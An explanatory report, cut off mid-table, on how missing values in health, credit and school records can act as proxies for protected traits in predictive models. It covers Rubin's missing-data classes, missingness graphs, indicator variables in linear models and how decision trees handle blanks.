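# How Predictive Models Use Missing Data as a Proxy for Protected Traits

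## What a missing value is and why it can point to a group

A missing value is an empty field in a record, such as a blood test with no result, a loan form with no income, or a questionnaire with a skipped question. Records about people have many of them, and a model that predicts illness, loan repayment or school results has to handle each one somehow. Suppose two 58-year-old women have the same undiagnosed heart disease. One has a cholesterol result on file, but the other doesn't because the clinic had no appointment she could take without losing a day's pay. The way a model that predicts heart attacks handles that missing result will affect her predicted risk and perhaps her treatment.

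The women are invented, but their situation is common. US guidelines now base a threshold for starting certain drugs on the American Heart Association's PREVENT equations, which cannot produce a score without cholesterol and kidney values. Harris, Bilker and colleagues (2026) point out in *The coverage gap in PREVENT* that for many patients a laboratory test means another appointment, transport, time away from work, childcare and a copay (the patient's share of the bill).

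A cholesterol result can also be missing because a family doctor thought the patient's risk was too low to order the test, an example Groenwold (2020) gives in *Informative missingness in electronic health record systems*. A patient without a result then probably has a better outlook than a patient with one, whatever that result was.

### Records, fields and predictions

A predictive model learns from a table of past cases. Each row is one person's record, each column is a field such as age or blood pressure, and one column holds the outcome, the thing the model will later have to predict. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the outcomes in those past records. In use, the model receives the record of someone whose outcome nobody knows yet and returns a prediction, usually a probability. Three invented patients might look like this:

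| Patient | Age | Systolic blood pressure | Cholesterol (mmol/L) | Mask | Heart attack within ten years | Why the field is blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 58 | 128 | 6.9 | 0, 0, 0 | yes | |
| B | 58 | 128 | blank | 0, 0, 1 | yes | no appointment |
| C | 58 | 128 | blank | 0, 0, 1 | no | doctor saw no need |

A real dataset would usually lack the last column. Without it, B and C have identical inputs, so a model has to give them the same prediction.

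The empty cholesterol fields are missing values, or gaps for short. The mask is the list of zeros and ones that marks which fields of a record are empty. A developer can give the model one entry of the mask as a separate input, called a missingness indicator. The model can then raise or lower a prediction because a value is absent. Such indicators are easy to make. *ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score built on the British health study UK Biobank, had 38 predictors for 500,410 participants. Age was complete for everyone. The researchers made a yes-or-no indicator for each of the other 37 predictors and estimated how strongly each indicator was associated with later dementia. Statisticians call missingness informative when the mask is associated with the outcome.

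Many algorithms accept only complete rows of numbers, so before training, developers often fill the gaps with an estimated or fixed value, such as the average of the known values. This is called imputation. Developers commonly enter a normal value for any laboratory test that nobody ordered, assuming that someone would have ordered it if the result were likely to be abnormal. That value would be roughly right for patient C but badly wrong for patient B. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025), in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, consider the practice a likely source of bias.

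Some missing values never show up as blanks. *Constructing Epidemiologic Cohorts from Electronic Health Record Data* describes "hidden missingness" in diagnoses. Health records list the diseases doctors found, but rarely those they looked for and ruled out. Researchers then code every unlisted disease as absent, so a patient nobody examined gets the same "no" as one who tested negative. A mask computed from such data would contain a zero for both patients.

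In *Characterizing and Managing Missing Structured Data in Electronic Health Records*, Beaulieu-Jones, Lavage and colleagues (2018) studied 143 laboratory tests from a Pennsylvania health system with 602,366 patients. For each test, they trained a model to predict from a patient's other results whether that test was on file. They measured each model's accuracy by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the test on file than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. If results were missing by chance, the AUCs would be near 0.5. Only 38 of the 143 tests had an AUC below 0.55, and the 30 tests most often on file averaged 0.82, so the gaps in these records were mostly not due to chance.

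Missing data is more than a technical matter because the pattern of missing values can be related to who people are. A protected trait is a characteristic, such as race, sex, age or disability, that law or policy forbids as a basis for certain decisions. Developers often respond to such rules by leaving the trait out of a model's inputs, which produces a group-blind model. But other inputs can carry the same information. *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn patients' race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. An input becomes a proxy when it influences a prediction at least partly because it is associated with a protected trait. Both a missingness indicator and a value that a developer fills in for a missing one can be proxies.

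### Missing inputs, missing outcomes and missing traits

Here, "missing" refers only to an empty input field, such as patient B's cholesterol result. Research on fair prediction also uses the word for two other problems.

The outcome can also be missing. A bank learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan. In *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness*, Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) give the example of a well-known German credit dataset that contains only people whose loans a bank approved. A model that treats groups equally on that dataset may still treat them unequally among all applicants. Goel and colleagues prove that more data of the same kind does not fix this, because each group's error rates, when computed from approved applicants without adjustment, do not converge on the true rates for all applicants.

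The protected trait itself may also be unknown. This is mainly a problem for auditors, who cannot compare a model's error rates between ethnic groups without knowing who belongs to which. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) gives the usual reasons: the institution never collected the trait, people declined to provide it, or its records are inconsistent. In *Using classification and regression trees (CART) to investigate unknown ethnicity records*, Dean and Ruddle (2026) examined 24 million attendances at English emergency departments in 2023/24 and found that 14.91% had no usable ethnicity recorded.

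These problems arise at different stages. A missing outcome harms training and testing but doesn't matter when the model is in use, because nobody's outcome is known yet. A missing protected trait doesn't change the predictions of a model that doesn't use the trait, but it makes the model harder to audit. A missing input affects training and comes up again whenever a new person has the same field empty, so the model needs a rule for handling it at both stages.

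People still mix these problems up, partly because, as Goel and colleagues complain, papers on fairness study different scenarios and have no common terminology for missing data. Another reason is that the problems occur together in the same records. When a dataset leaves out rejected applicants, their inputs, outcomes and traits are all missing. In the emergency records, 62 other fields were more often empty when ethnicity was unknown. The share of blanks rose most in the fields for clinical investigations, by about 15 percentage points.

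The same column can also be an ordinary input in one model and the protected trait in another, as race is in *Fairness without Imputation* (Jeong, Wang and Calmon, 2022). In the paper's experiment on US census data, sex was the protected trait and race was an input, and the researchers deleted a fifth of the race entries to create missing values. In their work on school records, race was the protected trait, and they dropped every student whose race was missing.

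### Where gaps come from

The main sources are few, and most apply well beyond medicine.

- Some people have no access to the place where the measurement happens; Gurupur, Hooshmand and colleagues (2025), in *Incompleteness of Electronic Health Records*, cite evidence of less reliable records for patients who delay care or go without it because of cost.
- Sometimes nobody asks, as when a busy walk-in centre treats a cut hand and skips the questions about background.
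- Sometimes nobody thinks the value necessary, which is the likely reason why all 707 patients in *Prediction Modeling from an EHR-Derived Allostatic Load Index with Informatively Missing Biomarkers* (2026) had a blood pressure reading and fewer than 1% had a result for homocysteine, a specialised blood test.
- People decline to answer, and Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Missing Values*, note that some do so because they expect a truthful answer to lead to an unfair decision.
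- The field may not apply, for example when a form asks for a second parent's job and the child has one parent.
- Records also go astray, whether through a fault in data entry or, as patients and researchers told a workshop that George, Luchenski and colleagues (2017) describe in *Listening to the Silence*, when a patient moves house or changes doctor.

Some datasets record a few of these reasons separately. The English emergency records have one code for patients who chose not to state their ethnicity (7.75% of attendances) and another for patients who were not asked or could not answer (5.67%). Another 1.50% are blank. Most models get less detail than this. If a developer merges such codes into a single "missing" value, the model receives the same input for a patient who refused to answer as for one who was never asked.

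The list also shows that a value can be missing for reasons unrelated to the person. Dean and Ruddle found that the site a patient attended was the best predictor of whether their ethnicity was unknown, and they see the problem as one of particular providers. George and colleagues likewise heard that much of what enters the notes depends on individual clinicians' habits. But because different clinics serve different neighbourhoods, even blanks caused purely by a clinic's sloppy paperwork can be more common in one group than in another.

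### Gaps that differ between groups

Every one of these sources can fall unevenly. Jeong and colleagues mention low-income patients who turn down expensive tests, print too small for elderly respondents, and questions too difficult for people who are not native speakers of the language. Their best evidence comes from the High School Longitudinal Study, a US survey of more than 23,000 students at 944 schools, together with their parents and teachers. They compared White and Asian students with students from under-represented minorities, by which they mean Black, Hispanic, Native American and Pacific Islander students. In the parent survey the minority students generally had 6 to 7% more missing values, and on questions about a second caregiver 15% more. These are differences in percentage points, as the rates for single questions make clear:

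| Share of students with no value (%) | White and Asian | Under-represented minority | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How far the student identifies with mathematics | 4.8 | 7.8 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| Student's confidence in mathematics | 14.0 | 20.1 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Plans to take advanced calculus | 7.6 | 12.1 | 14.2 | 12.1 |
| First caregiver's education | 22.8 | 29.8 | 29.6 | 27.5 |
| Second caregiver's education | 35.8 | 51.0 | 44.5 | 43.4 |

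According to Jeong and colleagues, the second-caregiver field is blank more often for the minority students because more of them live with a single parent and have nobody to enter there. The blank is a real but weak clue to group membership. In a school with equal numbers from both groups, learning that this field is empty would raise the chance that a student belongs to the minority group from 50% to about 59%.

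In the figures for mathematical identity, boys and girls both have higher rates of missing values than either of the two racial groups. This would be impossible if every student belonged to one of those groups, so the comparison by sex must include other students with many more missing values. These are most likely students whose race is itself missing. If so, missing values tend to occur together in the school survey, as they do in the emergency records.

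How much the gaps differ between groups depends on the trait and the field. The difference between boys and girls was only one or two points. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues looked at three other datasets popular in fairness research (US census incomes, criminal defendants in Florida and passengers of the Titanic) and found only small correlations between gaps and protected traits, though they add that few values were missing. Evidence from hospitals is also mixed. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* reports fewer test orders for female, Black and publicly insured patients in one intensive care database. Pradhan and colleagues, however, found that patients with sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) had about the same chance of a first-day lactate test regardless of sex or language, and that Black patients had a slightly higher chance. Whether a gap points to a group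 therefore has to be measured for each field.

A measured difference in missingness between groups does not show whether a model that relies on a gap is using a fact about the person's risk or a fact about the person's group. The rest of this report addresses that question. Statisticians classify gaps by whether a value is missing completely at random (MCAR), in a way that depends only on observed data (MAR), or in a way that depends on unobserved data (MNAR). This classification helps with part of the question, but it concerns the cause of a gap and does not determine which uses of it are fair.

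Often the answer will be some of both. Harris and colleagues, who want a heart-risk model that works without laboratory values, suggest that the model could include an indicator for whether laboratory results are available, because a lack of testing carries information about both access to healthcare and cardiovascular risk. For a patient like B, the indicator might raise a risk estimate that would otherwise be too low and lead to her getting the test she missed. In a lender's model, the same kind of indicator could lead the lender to reject an applicant because people with similar paperwork have defaulted more often.

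## Random and non-random gaps: the theory of missing data

Most researchers still describe missing data in the terms the statistician Donald Rubin set out in 1976. Until then, according to Mohan and Pearl's *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), analysts commonly assumed that values went missing purely by chance. Rubin worked out how far they could relax this assumption and still get correct answers.

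### Rubin's three mechanisms

Let X stand for all the values in a record, including those nobody wrote down, and let R stand for its mask, in which 1 means missing. The missingness mechanism is the probability of each possible mask given the values, P(R | X). It falls into one of three classes:

- **Missing completely at random (MCAR):** P(R | X) = P(R). The values have no bearing on the mask.
- **Missing at random (MAR):** P(R | X) = P(R | observed X). The mask may depend on values that are on file but, given those, not on the missing ones.
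- **Missing not at random (MNAR):** neither equation holds. Even given everything on file, the chance of a gap depends on something that is missing.

Mohan and Pearl use the example of a school that takes each pupil's age and sex from its own records and asks the pupils for their weight. If some pupils lose their questionnaires by accident, the weights are missing completely at random (MCAR). If teenagers rebel and refuse to answer, the weights are missing at random (MAR), because the gaps depend on age, which the school has on record for every pupil. If obese pupils leave the question blank out of embarrassment, the weights are missing not at random (MNAR).

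The names are misleading, because gaps can be "missing at random" even if every one of them belongs to a fifteen-year-old. The definitions also vary, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) show in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* Rubin's 1976 paper did not use the term MCAR, and his MAR condition concerned only the mask that occurred. Most later authors require the condition to hold for every mask that could have occurred. Heitjan and Diggle once disagreed in print over whether a dataset without any gaps was MAR. Heitjan said it was, since nothing was missing, but Diggle disagreed because the chance of a gap depended on a value that could have been missing. Diggle's stricter reading is more useful for predictive models, since the next applicant may have a mask that never occurred in training.

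### When an analyst can ignore the mechanism

Suppose the school has 400 pupils and gets these answers (the numbers are invented):

| Age group | Pupils | Gave their weight | Obese among those who did | Left it blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger | 200 | 200 | 20 | 0 |
| Older | 200 | 100 | 30 | 100 |

Of the 300 pupils who answered, 50 are obese, or 16.7%. If refusal depends only on age, that figure is too low, because older pupils are more often obese and half of them refused to answer. Under MAR, the 100 older pupils who refused have about the same obesity rate as the 100 who answered, so about 30 of them are obese too. That makes about 80 obese pupils out of 400, or 20%. The analyst needs each pupil's age to make this estimate, but doesn't need to know why teenagers refuse.

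Rubin proved a general version of this. Let θ stand for the unknown quantities that describe the pupils, such as the obesity rate at each age, and φ for those that describe the mechanism, such as the refusal rates. The likelihood is the probability of the data on file, treated as a function of θ and φ. For one record with values x and mask r, it is a sum over everything the missing values could have been:

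L(θ, φ) = Σ f(x; θ) × g(r | x; φ)

Here f is the probability of the values and g the probability of the mask given the values. Under MAR, g is the same whatever the missing values are, so it comes out of the sum:

L(θ, φ) = g(r | observed x; φ) × Σ f(x; θ)

Since g does not contain θ, the θ that maximises the remaining sum also maximises the whole likelihood. The analyst can therefore estimate θ without modelling the mechanism, which statisticians then call ignorable. *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values* (Josse, Prost and Varoquaux, 2019) restates this theorem, which also requires θ and φ to be distinct, meaning that no value of one rules out any value of the other.

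That condition can fail. Wu, Wang and McLachlan (2025), in *Informative missingness and its implications in semi-supervised learning*, consider datasets in which human annotators classify the clear cases and skip the ambiguous ones. Whether a label is missing depends only on the case's recorded features, so the labels are MAR. But a case's ambiguity depends on where the classes overlap, and therefore on θ, so the pattern of missing labels carries information about θ. A classifier that models this pattern correctly can make fewer errors than one trained on a complete set of labels. The missing values here are outcomes, not inputs, but the example shows that missingness can be informative even when data are MAR.

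Ignorability also applies only to estimating θ, which describes the population. It doesn't justify dropping incomplete records, which in the school example would give the wrong answer of 16.7%, or disregarding the mask in a predictive model. Seaman and colleagues worry that practitioners take the term to mean they can generally forget that data are missing.

### Telling MAR from MNAR

The figure of 20% depends on the assumption that the older pupils who refused resemble those who answered. If none of the 100 who refused were obese, the school's rate would be 12.5%, and if all of them were, it would be 37.5%. The table is consistent with both rates, and choosing between them would require the 100 missing weights. *A fresh look at ignorability for likelihood inference* (2018) makes the general point that investigators cannot validate their model of the missingness against the data, because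 the data they would need are missing.

The observed data can sometimes rule out a mechanism. MCAR is the easiest to refute. In the school, half the older pupils refused and none of the younger ones did, so the gaps are not MCAR. The Pennsylvania study of laboratory tests refuted MCAR in much the same way.

MAR is harder to test. Mohan and Pearl use a slightly stricter definition than Rubin's, in which gaps may depend only on fields that are complete for everyone. They prove that data can contradict this version whenever at least two fields have gaps. Suppose the school also asks about family income and some pupils skip that question. Under strict MAR, among pupils of the same age who gave their weight, the heavier ones should skip the income question no more often than the lighter ones. If they skip it more often, strict MAR is false. If they don't, it may still be false, because the comparison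 leaves out pupils who withheld their weight out of embarrassment about it. If only one field has gaps, the data cannot test strict MAR.

So a developer who has to justify a treatment of gaps to a regulator or a client must rely on knowledge of how the gaps arose, because the data cannot provide the justification. Researchers disagree about how often such knowledge supports MAR. Rubin argued that the assumption becomes more credible the more an analyst records about each person. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contrasts this with the scepticism of econometricians, who point out that people often choose whether their data go missing, and that the choice may depend on the missing value itself. Even Roderick Little, Rubin's frequent co-author, conceded in 2021 that "we usually cannot tell from the observed data whether or not MAR applies". For a form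 that asks about debts or convictions, the econometricians seem to have the better case.

*Sensitivity analysis method in the presence of a missing not at random ordinal independent variable* (2025) reports that some authors recommend MAR as a starting point. Analysts usually then run a sensitivity analysis, repeating the calculation under different assumptions. *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) states that MNAR makes either a sensitivity analysis or some extra assumption unavoidable. The school could report that its obesity rate is 20% if the pupils who refused are like those who answered, and 27.5% if they are twice as likely to be obese. A more expensive option is to collect some of the missing values. If a nurse weighed a random sample of the 100 pupils, the school would have evidence about the rest.

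### Gaps with causes of their own

Because the justification has to refer to causes, Mohan and Pearl propose drawing them. In an ordinary causal graph, each variable is a point and an arrow runs from cause to effect. A missingness graph adds a point R for each incomplete field to represent whether its value is missing, with arrows into R from whatever causes the gap. In the school example, if weights are missing because questionnaires were lost, no arrow leads to R. If the cause is rebellion, an arrow runs from age to R, and if it is embarrassment, an arrow runs from weight itself. The arrows show whether the data are MCAR, MAR or MNAR.

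The graph also shows whether a distribution is recoverable, meaning that some method would arrive at the true distribution given enough data. If rebellion is the only cause of gaps, the joint distribution of sex, weight and age is recoverable in three steps:

1. By the rules of probability, P(sex, weight, age) = P(sex, weight | age) × P(age).
2. Age is the only cause of the gap, so within an age group the pupils who answered are like those who didn't. The analyst can therefore replace P(sex, weight | age) with P(sex, weight | age, R = 0), the distribution among those who answered.
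3. When R = 0 the weight on file is the true weight, so every remaining term is something the school can count.

This is the calculation that gave 20%. The same result comes from weighting each complete record by the inverse of its probability of being complete. Half the older pupils answered, so each one who did counts twice, and 20 + 2 × 30 is again 80. *Weighting-Based Identification and Estimation in Graphical Models of Missing Data* (2026) expresses the general rule as an identity, which is P(X) = P(X, R = 0) / P(R = 0 | X) when R = 0 denotes a complete record. Recovering P(X) therefore depends on whether the analyst can work out P(R = 0 | X) from the data.

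This is usually impossible when a value causes its own absence. Mohan and Pearl give the example of a survey that asks only about income, which the very rich and the very poor are reluctant to reveal. To correct for the missing rich people, the analyst would need to know what share of rich people answered. That depends on how many rich people the survey reached, which the gaps conceal however large the sample is. Statisticians call this kind of missingness self-masking, and recent work still often assumes it does not occur, as *Generalizing Identifiability Results in Causal Discovery from Complete Data to Missing Data Settings* (2026) does.

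Some distributions can be recovered even when the data are MNAR. Suppose people with large debts tend to leave their income blank, and people with high incomes tend to leave their debts blank. These data are MNAR, but Mohan and Pearl show that the joint distribution of income and debt is recoverable as long as neither value affects whether it is missing itself, and whether one is missing doesn't affect whether the other is.

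Even under self-masking, the distribution of the missing values can sometimes be recovered if another field is complete. Suppose a lender knows whether each applicant has enough work experience, income is either high or low, and whether applicants reveal their income depends only on that income. Among those who reveal a high income, 90% have the experience, and among those who reveal a low one, 40% do. Since only income affects who reveals it, the same percentages hold for high and low earners who left the field blank. If 60% of all applicants have the experience, the share h with a high income must satisfy 0.9h + 0.4(1 − h) = 0.6, so h is 40%. The method is Mohan and Pearl's, applied here to invented numbers. It fails if experienced applicants are more willing to fill in forms whatever they earn.

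Mohan and Pearl also construct two graphs that no statistical test can tell apart, although the joint distribution is recoverable in only one of them. They therefore doubt that Rubin's three classes are worth keeping. An analyst needs a model of what caused the gaps to decide which class a dataset belongs to, and can use that model to ask directly what is recoverable. The criticism is fair, though the labels remain a convenient shorthand.

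### Data shaped by past decisions

Goel and colleagues apply missingness graphs to the problem of the lender who learns only about the people whose loans it approved. In their version whole rows are missing and not single fields, so one variable, the past decision, acts as the gap for every column at once. What is recoverable depends on who made the decisions and what they could see:

| How the past decisions came about | Is the outcome, given recorded features and trait, recoverable? | Is the distribution of features among all applicants recoverable? |
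|---|---|---|
| An algorithm used only recorded features | Yes | No |
| A person also used unrecorded facts that affect the outcome only through recorded features | Yes | No |
| A person also used unrecorded facts that affect the outcome directly | No | No |
| Two rounds of selection, both on recorded features | Yes | No |

The same reasoning applies to human decisions made with an algorithm's advice. For example, a judge may see that a defendant's family came to court, but the file doesn't mention it. If family support makes reoffending less likely and also influences the judge's decision, released defendants will differ in risk from detained defendants with identical files, and more data on released defendants won't remove the difference.

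Every entry in the last column is "No" because the features influence the decision that removes them, which is another case of self-masking. A fairness method that needs the distribution of features among all applicants therefore needs data from outside the lender's files. Goel and colleagues show that a method can sometimes be designed to avoid this need. Their method for selection in several rounds uses only the recoverable quantities, and on three datasets it was about as precise as a method that assumes full knowledge.

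They also tested what happens when developers ignore the problem. From the census income data and the Florida defendant data, they deleted the training records that a simple model rated least favourably, and they left the test data complete. On the defendant data, one method meant to equalise the rate of favourable decisions between groups left a gap of 2.3 percentage points on the training records and 26.5 points on the test data. The other three methods they tried also missed their targets or did worse than with complete training data. The deletions were artificial because no real dataset exists both with and without its missing rows.

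The same reasoning applies to a single blank field. When a doctor orders a cholesterol test because the patient looks unwell, the doctor is using a fact that isn't in the record and that directly affects the patient's future.

### Why prediction depends on the outcome

Rubin's classes describe how the mask R relates to the values X. They give no special role to the outcome Y that the model predicts, and Josse and colleagues note that researchers have seldom discussed what the classes mean for prediction. Informative missingness, the link between R and Y, is what matters for prediction. *The Missing Indicator Method* (Van Ness, Halpin-Gregorio and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes this link from the missingness mechanism.

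Gaps can be MNAR without helping to predict the outcome. Suppose the school wants to predict exam marks, and heavier pupils hide their weight. If weight is unrelated to marks or age, the gaps are MNAR but don't help predict marks. Van Ness and colleagues therefore go too far when they state that MAR and MNAR data are always informative if X and Y are related. Age could be related to marks, which would satisfy their condition, and the gaps in weight would still not help predict marks.

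Now suppose that older pupils refuse to give their weight and also get better marks. The gaps are MAR, and a blank predicts a better mark. But it does so only as long as the model doesn't have the pupil's age. So the useful comparison is between a prediction from the recorded fields alone and a prediction from those fields plus the gap. Write W for the fields that are always complete. By Bayes' rule,

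P(Y | W, R = 1) = P(Y | W) × P(R = 1 | W, Y) / P(R = 1 | W)

If the outcome is independent of the gap given W, the two probabilities in the fraction are equal and cancel, so the gap adds no information about the outcome beyond what W provides. *I Prefer not to Say* (2022) proves this for a field that people may choose to leave blank, using a version of MAR in which the gap must be independent of the outcome as well as of the missing value, given W. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (2026) also includes the outcome in its definitions. The result doesn't follow from a definition that mentions only X, because the gap could still depend on the outcome in some other way.

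Developers cannot test whether gaps are MAR or MNAR, but they can test whether gaps are associated with the outcome, because the training data record both the outcome and which values are missing. Developers will therefore often know that a gap predicts default or disease without knowing why. Van Ness and colleagues use such a test to choose which missingness indicators to give a model.

### What happens when a developer deletes the protected trait

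Mathur, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random*, stress that whether data are MAR or MNAR depends on the set of variables considered, so adding or removing a variable can change the mechanism. A developer who builds a group-blind model removes the protected trait, and so can change the mechanism in this way.

Suppose that a single field X has gaps and that they depend only on a person's group S. The gap rate is r₀ in group 0 and r₁ in group 1. While the data include S,

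P(R = 1 | X, S) = P(R = 1 | S)

and the data are MAR, because S is on file for everyone. Now the developer deletes S. The chance of a gap at a given value x becomes an average of the two rates, weighted by how common each group is at that value:

P(R = 1 | X = x) = r₀ + (r₁ − r₀) × P(S = 1 | X = x)

If S affects X, for instance because one group has lower incomes, then P(S = 1 | X = x) changes with x. If gap rates also differ between the groups, the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, and the data are MNAR, even though people fill in the form just as before. Other recorded fields can restore MAR only if X provides no further information about S once those fields are known.

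The appendix to the paper by Jeong and colleagues contains numbers for this case, as part of the proof of their Lemma 1. By that lemma, each group can be MCAR (or MAR) while the population as a whole is not, and the population can be MCAR (or MAR) while the groups are not. The two groups are equally large, X is 0 or 1, and there are no other fields. The table converts their probabilities into gap rates:

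| Example | People | Gap rate when X = 0 | Gap rate when X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups MCAR, population not | Group 0 | 10% | 10% |
| | Group 1 | 90% | 90% |
| | Everyone | 18% | 82% |
| Population MCAR, groups not | Group 0 | 80% | 40% |
| | Group 1 | 20% | 60% |
| | Everyone | 50% | 50% |

In the upper example, X is 1 for 10% of group 0 and 90% of group 1. Within each group, the value of X has no effect on whether it is missing, but in the pooled data X is missing four times as often when its value is 1 as when it is 0. In the lower example, missingness depends on the value of X in both groups, but the gaps look random in the pooled data, so an analyst who checked only the whole population would not detect the dependence.

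The half of the lemma shown in the upper example matters more in practice, because it requires only that the groups differ in both their gap rates and their values, as they often do in records about people. The lower example works only because the patterns in the two groups cancel exactly. If group 0 made up 60% of the population, the overall rates would be 56% and 48%, and the gaps would no longer be MCAR.

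Keeping more variables is not always safer. Mathur and colleagues concluded that analysts estimating missing values in a Swedish health survey should leave out income, because including it pulled the results towards zero. They advise keeping the complete variables that causally affect either the incomplete field or its gaps. Here the protected trait, S, affects both, so by that rule an analyst needs it to handle the gaps, even though law or policy may forbid the model to use it.

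Deleting S also changes what the gap can predict. Suppose the outcome has no influence of its own on who leaves the field blank. With S in the model, P(Y | S, R = 1) = P(Y | S), so a blank adds nothing to what the group already indicates. Without S, the prediction for someone with a blank is an average over the groups:

P(Y | R = 1) = P(Y | S = 0) × P(S = 0 | R = 1) + P(Y | S = 1) × P(S = 1 | R = 1)

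In the upper example, group 1 makes up half the population but 90% of the people with a blank. If the groups differ in how often they default or fall ill, the blank predicts that outcome, but only because it indicates the group.

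## How models use gaps when they make predictions

A model trained to predict as accurately as possible will use a gap in the data whenever the gap helps predict the outcome. Deleting the protected trait does not prevent this, and the model can often use gaps even if the developer never adds an indicator for missing values.

### The best prediction depends on the mask

In an invented example, 1,000 patients have the same age and blood pressure, but only half have a cholesterol result on file. Within ten years, 75 of the 500 patients without a result (15%) have a heart attack, compared with 25 of the 500 with a result (5%). The model is trained to minimise the squared error, which is the squared difference between prediction and outcome (1 for a heart attack, 0 for none), added up over all patients. Predicting 10% for everyone gives an error of 90. Predicting 15% for the patients without a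 result and 5% for the others gives 87.5, so training leads to the second set of predictions, regardless of why the 500 patients weren't tested.

In general, squared error is lowest when each person's prediction equals the average outcome among people with the same recorded values and the same mask. Josse and colleagues and Van Ness and colleagues both write this best predictor as a sum over all possible masks r:

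E[Y | observed X, R] = Σ E[Y | observed X, R = r] × 1(R = r)

The last factor is 1 for the person's own mask and 0 for every other, so only one term of the sum remains. The best predictor is in effect a separate model for each mask. A patient with a complete record gets a prediction based on age, blood pressure and cholesterol. A patient without a cholesterol result gets a prediction based on age and blood pressure, using a model estimated from other people without that result.

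Separate models for records with different gaps are useful even if a gap doesn't help predict the outcome once the recorded fields are known. Blood pressure is related to cholesterol, so a model without cholesterol values should usually give blood pressure a different weight from a model with them.

Nobody can train a separate model for every mask, because d incomplete fields allow 2^d masks. The 37 incomplete predictors of the UK Biobank dementia score allow about 137 billion masks, far more than the number of participants in the study. Practical methods therefore have to share information between masks. For example, *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* (Feng, Calmon and Wang, 2023) sorts the masks into a few clusters and trains one linear model on each. More often, developers train a single model and represent the gaps in a form it can process.

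### Indicators in a linear model

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. It needs a number in every field, so the developer usually fills a blank with the field's average and may add the missingness indicator as another input. Van Ness and colleagues work out what weight the indicator receives.

Their Theorem 3.1 covers the case of a single field. They subtract the average from the recorded values, so that the new average is 0, and enter 0 for every gap. They also subtract the overall average from the outcome Y. With X̃ for the filled field, the model is

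prediction = β × X̃ + γ × R

X̃ is 0 whenever R is 1, and R is 0 whenever the value is on file. Each record therefore affects only one of the two weights, and the algorithm estimates them separately. β is the same as it would be without the indicator, and

γ = E[Y | R = 1]

which is the average outcome among people with the gap. In the example, 15% of the patients without a result have a heart attack, compared with 10% overall, so γ is 5 percentage points and each of them gets a prediction of 15%. Without the indicator they would all get 10%. Ordinary software also adds a constant to the model. The constant would be 5%, the average among patients with a result, and the indicator's weight would be 10 points, but a blank would still lead to a prediction of 15%.

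Feng and colleagues point out that adding an indicator amounts to learning which value to fill in. The indicator's weight divided by the field's weight gives how far that value is above the average. If each extra mmol/L of cholesterol adds 4 points to the predicted risk, an indicator weight of 10 points has the same effect as filling in a cholesterol level 2.5 mmol/L above the average. Two developers may therefore end up with the same model even if one only imputed values and the other only added an indicator.

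With several fields the result depends on how they are related. Van Ness and colleagues prove three cases in their Theorem 3.2:

- If the gaps are MCAR and unrelated to the outcome, the indicators' weights are zero and the other weights don't change. This holds for the best linear model, which training approaches as the data grow.
- If the fields are independent of each other and each value alone affects whether it is missing, an indicator's weight is the average outcome of people with that gap minus the average outcome of people without it.
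- If fields come in related blocks, an indicator's weight also depends on the values and gaps of the other fields in its block.

The second case is the easiest to interpret, but fields in records about people are rarely independent. In the third case, a developer can't determine the effect of a gap from a single weight. If income and debt tend to be missing together, the model can split their joint effect between the two indicators in a way that makes it hard to tell how much each one matters.

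An indicator in a linear model can only raise or lower the prediction by a fixed amount. To get closer to the best predictor, a developer can also let a gap in one field change the weights of the others. Feng and colleagues do this by adding products of indicators and recorded values as inputs. The number of inputs then grows roughly with the number of incomplete fields times the total number of fields, which is far smaller than 2^d but can still be large.

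Adding inputs raises the risk of overfitting, in which a model learns accidental patterns in its training data. Van Ness and colleagues therefore propose a selective method that adds an indicator only if it is associated with the outcome. The method compares the average outcomes of people with and without the gap if the outcome is numerical, and uses a chi-squared test if it is categorical. A correction for the number of tests aims to keep the expected share of false discoveries among the chosen indicators at or below 10%. They chose this generous limit because they think leaving out a useful indicator does more harm than including a useless one. In simulated data with 10,000 records and 1,000 fields, the selective method made a linear model about as accurate as if the researchers had known in advance which gaps were informative. Adding every indicator worked less well when few gaps were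 informative.

They also tried both methods on MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care records from a Boston hospital, using 17 fields such as heart rate and blood pH. The three tasks were to predict whether a patient would die in hospital, whether they would leave within the next seven days, and which of 25 acute conditions they had. Indicators improved logistic regression (a linear model for probabilities) and a neural network on all three tasks, and did not make any model worse.

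In the mortality task, only 3 of the 17 indicators passed the selective method's test: inspired oxygen, height and blood pH. All 17 passed in the other two tasks. Height was missing for 83% of the patients in the mortality task. Failing to record a patient's height doesn't cause death, so the gap must be related to something else about the patients or their treatment.

The test cannot show why an indicator predicts the outcome, because it compares each indicator only with the outcome. An indicator that predicts the outcome only because it is associated with membership in a group also passes, so the selective method removes useless indicators but not proxies.

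### Trees that use gaps without an indicator

A decision tree sorts people by a series of splits, such as cholesterol above or below 6 mmol/L. It then predicts the average outcome of the people in the same final group, or leaf. To grow a tree, the algorithm tries many fields and thresholds and keeps the split that reduces the error most. A blank is neither above nor below 6, so the algorithm needs a rule for blanks.

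Josse and colleagues recommend a rule called "missing incorporated in attribute", or MIA. At each threshold the algorithm tries sending the blanks to the low side, then to the high side, and it also tries separating all blanks from all recorded values. Suppose that 400 of the 500 patients with a result have cholesterol of 6 or less and 12 of them have a heart attack, while 13 of the 100 with higher values do. The three splits then compare as follows:

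| Where the blanks go | First group | Second group | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| With low values | 900 patients, 9.7% risk | 100 patients, 13% risk | 89.9 |
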